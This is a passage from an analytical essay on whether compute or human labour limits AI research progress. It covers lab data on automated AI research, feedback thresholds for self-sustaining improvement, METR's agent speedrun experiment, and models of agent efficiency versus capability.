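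They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The model projects that AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. If a system has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. The largest models showed some signs that extra compute helps less as models grow. If it does, even the one-week milestone is seven years late rather than two.

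These dates are based on a trend that was already out of date. Epoch AI later found that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by about 40 per cent in October 2024, so AI systems could reach the milestones earlier with or without a slowdown. The model also rules out the possibility that AI systems take over research and speed it up without more compute.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that compute drives algorithmic progress. The steady growth of compute and time horizons up to 2025 fits this assumption, but it also fits progress that depends on staff. If algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute at all, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about a quarter instead of a half, and only because training runs would grow more slowly. A real slowdown in compute growth could therefore be good evidence of whether algorithmic progress depends on compute,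 if labs kept hiring through it.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding researchers to the model. With staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They gave labour two thirds of the weight, although compute had two thirds in the OpenAI budget estimate in the last section. Swapping the weights changes the result by only a few percentage points, because larger training runs account for about half the effect of compute in this model and don't depend on researchers. If companies short of money for chips also hired fewer people, the original 50 per cent result would hold.

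### Trials and surveys that could measure the effect

The most direct approach would be for a lab to vary its researchers' compute at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labour and experiment compute, then comparing what they achieve. This avoids the main problem with comparing labs, which is that labs with more chips may have earned them through earlier success.

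They call this expensive, and a rough calculation shows why. In an earlier example, a team with 2 million chip-hours a month found about one improvement a month. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling its chips would raise this to 1.4 on average, but the number would vary a lot from month to month by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a lab would need about 120 team-months on each budget, such as 20 teams on each for six months. At $2 per chip-hour, the experiment would use about $1.4 billion of compute. A lab as large as OpenAI would spend most of that on experiments anyway, but it would have to assign the extra chips to teams at random.

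Even a trial with 40 teams would mostly measure the value of compute for ordinary experiments, because a lab can run only a few near-frontier experiments at once and could not give each team a different number of them. The trial would also understate the value of compute, because teams at the same company share code and results, so teams with few chips would benefit from the discoveries of teams with many.

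A cheaper version of this experiment would use AI agents in place of human researchers. A lab could give identical copies of an agent the same research problem with different compute budgets, and repeat the trial many times. The results would show how much compute helps that agent, but they might not apply to human researchers, who might have better research taste and waste less of the extra compute.

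A survey would be the cheapest method. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answer about compute gives the compute exponent directly. For example, 1.4 times as much progress implies an exponent of about 0.5. If managers expect less than twice the progress from doubling both, the shortfall would show how much the lab loses by working in parallel.

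Comparing all three answers should also show whether compute and labour are complements or substitutes, but doubling is too small a change to make this clear. The table gives the answers a manager should give at different elasticities of substitution (σ), assuming that compute and labour have equal weight today and that working in parallel loses no progress.

| σ | Progress with twice as much of one input |
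|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46x |
| 1 | 1.41x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x |
| 0 | 1x |

A manager can't reliably tell 1.33x from 1.46x, so a survey should also cover a tenfold increase, for which the same two cases give 1.8x and 4.3x. But managers have experience with small changes in a team's budget and would have to imagine a tenfold one. OpenAI ran a similar survey, asking research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents, but it didn't ask how much faster they would make progress.

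No lab seems to have published results from a randomised trial of compute budgets. Whitfill and Wu were planning randomised trials in 2025, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside frontier labs as future work.

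## What automated researchers change

Until recently, a lab that was short of good researchers couldn't solve the problem by buying more chips. AI agents do research and run on chips, so as they take over more of the work, a lab's supply of labour depends more on its supply of compute. But the compute used to run agents is then unavailable for experiments.

Adding agents to the simple formula for research effort shows how much this matters:

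research effort = experiment compute^a × agent compute^b × staff^(1 − a − b)

Here a is the compute exponent, as before, and b is the percentage rise in research effort from 1 per cent more compute for agents. If a lab doubles all its chips and keeps the same staff, its research effort rises by a factor of 2^(a + b). The lab maximises its research effort by dividing its chips between experiments and agents in the ratio a to b. The table assumes that a is 0.5.

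| Agents' exponent (b) | Research effort after doubling all chips | Best share of chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41x | 100 per cent |
| 0.1 | 1.52x | 83 per cent |
| 0.25 | 1.68x | 67 per cent |
| 0.4 | 1.87x | 56 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2x | 50 per cent |

In the last row, agents do all the work people used to do, so chips are the only input left to buy and compute becomes the binding constraint, even if talent was before. This assumes the agents have the skills the lab was short of. If they can write code but can't tell a good idea from a bad one, the lab is still short of research taste.

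Experiments could also become scarce relative to labour. If the compute needed to run an agent falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, a fixed number of chips can supply 2.5 times as much agent labour after a year, but may run no more near-frontier experiments than before. How much this slows research depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which the estimates in the earlier section on substitution don't settle.

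People could remain the bottleneck for some time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides research into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next, and argues that whichever steps people keep will slow down the rest. By Amdahl's law, automating the last few steps speeds up research more than automating all the earlier ones did. Anthropic has already met this problem with code review, which became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code and humans still had to review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

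### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, their total runtime was less than the time people worked. The median researcher was using $600 or more of agent compute a day at list prices. That is about half of what a junior AI researcher earns in a day at $150 an hour, so OpenAI is getting a lot of its research labour by paying for compute.

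Runtime is a poor measure of agents' useful work, since an agent that spends a day on a bad idea counts as much as one that finds an improvement. Over the six months before the September report, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, so the success rates are approximate.

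The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored runs, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what they wrote. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents are removing some of the delays between experiments, while people still decide which experiments to run. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

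In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far Claude had automated it. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out, Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

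Even if the 26 per cent is right, it needn't mean much faster progress. If that share of the work took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At about the same time, Anthropic was saying that it had not doubled its pace. The company has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and its August risk report said its models had not reached it, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

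That position now looks out of date. In a November study, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened this range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. Anthropic's estimate for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, had been 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought none could explain why it had lasted.

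METR also said its figure might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Its own researchers disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In his statement, carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the company had withheld the causes of the speed-up partly because disclosing them could show other developers how to go faster.

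METR saw internal data, but the OpenAI figures and the 26 per cent are self-reported, and nobody outside the companies has verified them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### When progress would sustain itself

Better models do more research, which leads to better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three effects:

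return to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1 because they assume that algorithms and research effort both grew about 3x a year. The third effect is about 6.5, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by 0.065 points. The condition is therefore met if one extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

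At exactly that threshold, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the score by 0.065 points. That raises research effort by 1 per cent, which eventually improves algorithms by another 1 per cent, and the cycle repeats.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model did not make engineers more productive, and used Anthropic staff's own estimate that a more recent model made them 4 times as productive. This implies a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

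Feedback of this strength can still speed up research a lot. At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.58 per cent, then 0.34 per cent, and so on. These gains, including the first, add up to about 2.4 times the original improvement before they die out. So Anthropic could have doubled its pace, as METR estimates, while the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

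All the inputs are weakly supported, and changing one of them, the rate of algorithmic progress, can reverse the result. The 3x rate used here comes from a study of pre-training up to 2023. The table shows how the threshold changes with other published rates, assuming research effort still grew 3x a year.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
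| 2.5x | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3x | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9.4 per cent |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7.3 per cent |

At 10x a year, Anson Ho's personal estimate, the observed 9 per cent would be enough. It would be just enough at about 7x. The evidence doesn't clearly favour 3x over 10x, so we can't tell from the calibration which side of the threshold labs are on.

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from growth in total staff and in the world's AI chips, because labs don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents. They leave out agents, whose share of OpenAI's research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than 3x, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

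The 6.5 figure comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, so it applies to algorithmic progress only if better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more training compute. They may not, because some of the most valuable methods bring most of their benefit in large training runs. If a lab held training compute fixed, further algorithmic improvements might add less capability than the figure implies.

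The 9 per cent figure is the weakest input. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR has argued, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast doesn't produce four times as much research if experiments take as long as before. But 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the effect has probably been rising. Anthropic staff later reported a 12-fold gain with the company's best internal model, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If they were right, a doubling would meet the 15 per cent threshold only if the new model scored at most about 4.5 points higher.

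Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the same effect, which shows more directly how agents compete with experiments:

rise in research effort per point = value of one point, measured in extra agents × agents' share of research spending

Older research on trading training compute for inference implies that one extra point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more agents. At 30 per cent, the feedback would reach the threshold only if agents took up about half of all research spending, with people and experiments sharing the rest. At 15 per cent, it would only just reach the threshold even if a lab spent everything on agents. Labs don't publish the share they spend on agents, but if experiments still take most of their research compute, the feedback is probably well below the threshold by this method.

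The calibration leaves out one way around these limits, the slower economic feedback in which better models bring in the money for more chips.

### How much agents find for their money

METR (2026) measured what agents can discover on their own with a given budget that includes the cost of their experiments. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

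METR estimated from interviews that a person needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to make a further 1 per cent improvement. It then gave agents up to $10,000 each over five days, and 32 GPUs for their experiments. The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it does as well as people would with the same money. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets but worse on larger ones.

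The horizon depends heavily on how much a 1 per cent improvement by people is assumed to cost.

| Assumed cost of a 1 per cent improvement by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were only random variation in training times, so both models had horizons of zero. The two models in the table made the training run about 1 to 1.5 per cent faster. The contest's maintainer thought roughly half of that speed-up was worth adopting and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings.

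The agents ran short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste by giving the agents constant access to so many GPUs. But it found that cheaper experiments would probably not have let them find much more. Two leading human contestants, who set 25 of the 82 records between them, each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

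An earlier model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty compares AI research to picking apples. An agent picks the low apples cheaply but can't reach the higher ones, so running it twice as long or running two copies doesn't double the harvest. People are slower but can reach higher. On this account, a lab gains little by spending more on the same agents once they have picked the apples they can reach, and would do better to use the chips to train a more capable model.

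This is good evidence that buying more agent labour is not yet like hiring more researchers. It is much weaker evidence on whether experiments will limit better agents. Each trial took under two minutes, so the contest's experiments were not comparable to near-frontier ones, and METR tested agents working alone rather than with people. Both labs have also released stronger models since.

### A model with two conditions

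The apple-picking model assumes that agents are plentiful and limited only by their ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, also accounts for the compute needed to run them. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. He holds the number of chips and people fixed.

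Both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If agents become cheaper but can't do new kinds of task, work piles up behind the tasks that only people can do. If agents can do more kinds of task but don't become cheaper, the lab has to spread the same amount of agent labour over more work. The condition for efficiency is:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs > 1

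Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5x a year and the number of researchers about 2.4x, which gives a return of 1.07 (0.92 ÷ 0.86 in continuous rates). The return for capability is 3.45. He repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of runaway progress, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

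The capability figure seems too optimistic. It is based on METR's time horizons and assumes that each doubling lets AI do 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. The horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days, so the share left for people would fall by more than 90 per cent in a year. Anthropic's 26 per cent, if it is right, is a large rise in six months but much slower than that. OpenAI's agents also still needed help with many tasks that take people only half a day.

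Tadepalli calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, but his model leaves out both experiment and training compute. All the chips in it run agents, so none are set aside for experiments. If a lab needs chips for both agents and experiments, agents that need less compute won't be enough to keep progress accelerating on a fixed number of chips. The lab would presumably also have to increase what it learns from each chip-hour of experiments fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The model treats agents with better research taste than any person only as a gain in efficiency, though they are the agents most likely to get more out of experiments.

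### More experiments or better ones

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and only compute limits the pace. The argument is that agents would eventually have far more ideas than a lab could test, as people at OpenAI and Google say they already do. Adding more agents would then help little, and the lab would speed up only as fast as it could get more chips or reduce the compute its experiments need.

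The main objection is that better agents would need less compute for their experiments. They could choose more promising ideas, stop bad runs sooner and find smaller tests that answer the same question. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill by having models and human experts propose experiments under the same compute and time limits, then comparing how efficiently each uses the compute. A model that reached the same result with a third of the compute would help a lab as much as tripling its chips, at least for that kind of experiment.

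Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of these decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This is another self-reported figure. Choosing between options better than a human researcher is also easier than thinking of an option nobody has considered.

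Developers are building the same skills into research agents. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a group of agents that review the existing evidence and run checks on ordinary processors before using any GPUs, then watch the training run and reconsider the plan if something goes wrong. It also describes other systems that test changes on small samples of data or use cheap experiments to choose settings for expensive ones. Human researchers already do most of this, but an agent can watch every run all night. Agents can also waste compute, as METR's did. *ComputeWise* (2026) covers how to measure and reduce that waste.

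How much compute agents save depends on which experiments they make unnecessary. In the earlier example, a lab tests ideas in three rounds, using 0.1, 1 and 3 times the compute of its final run. If agents made the first two rounds unnecessary, the lab would save only 27 per cent of its experiment compute. If they also chose ideas well enough for the lab to skip half of the large tests, it would save 63 per cent, equivalent to having 2.7 times as many chips for experiments.

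The disagreement is mostly about whether agents can predict what will happen in large models without training them. Yandex's rewritten training text looked good in small tests but disappointed in larger ones, and better judgement might not have been enough to predict that. However, agents could learn to predict such failures from the records of thousands of earlier experiments, which no person has time to read. A lab would still need a lot of compute to produce those records.

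Anthropic's acceleration gives some support to the view that experiments will need less compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a shortage of compute evidently didn't prevent a large speed-up. But the public version doesn't show how much compute Anthropic's experiments used, and the company may have had enough chips for this stage of automation.

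Labs' spending could help show which side is right. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking capital's share of AI research spending, which should rise as chips replace people. But that share would rise whether labs bought the chips for agents or for experiments, so labs would also have to publish the split between the two. If a lab gave most of its new research chips to experiments even as its agents became better and cheaper, that would suggest experiments were the scarcer input.
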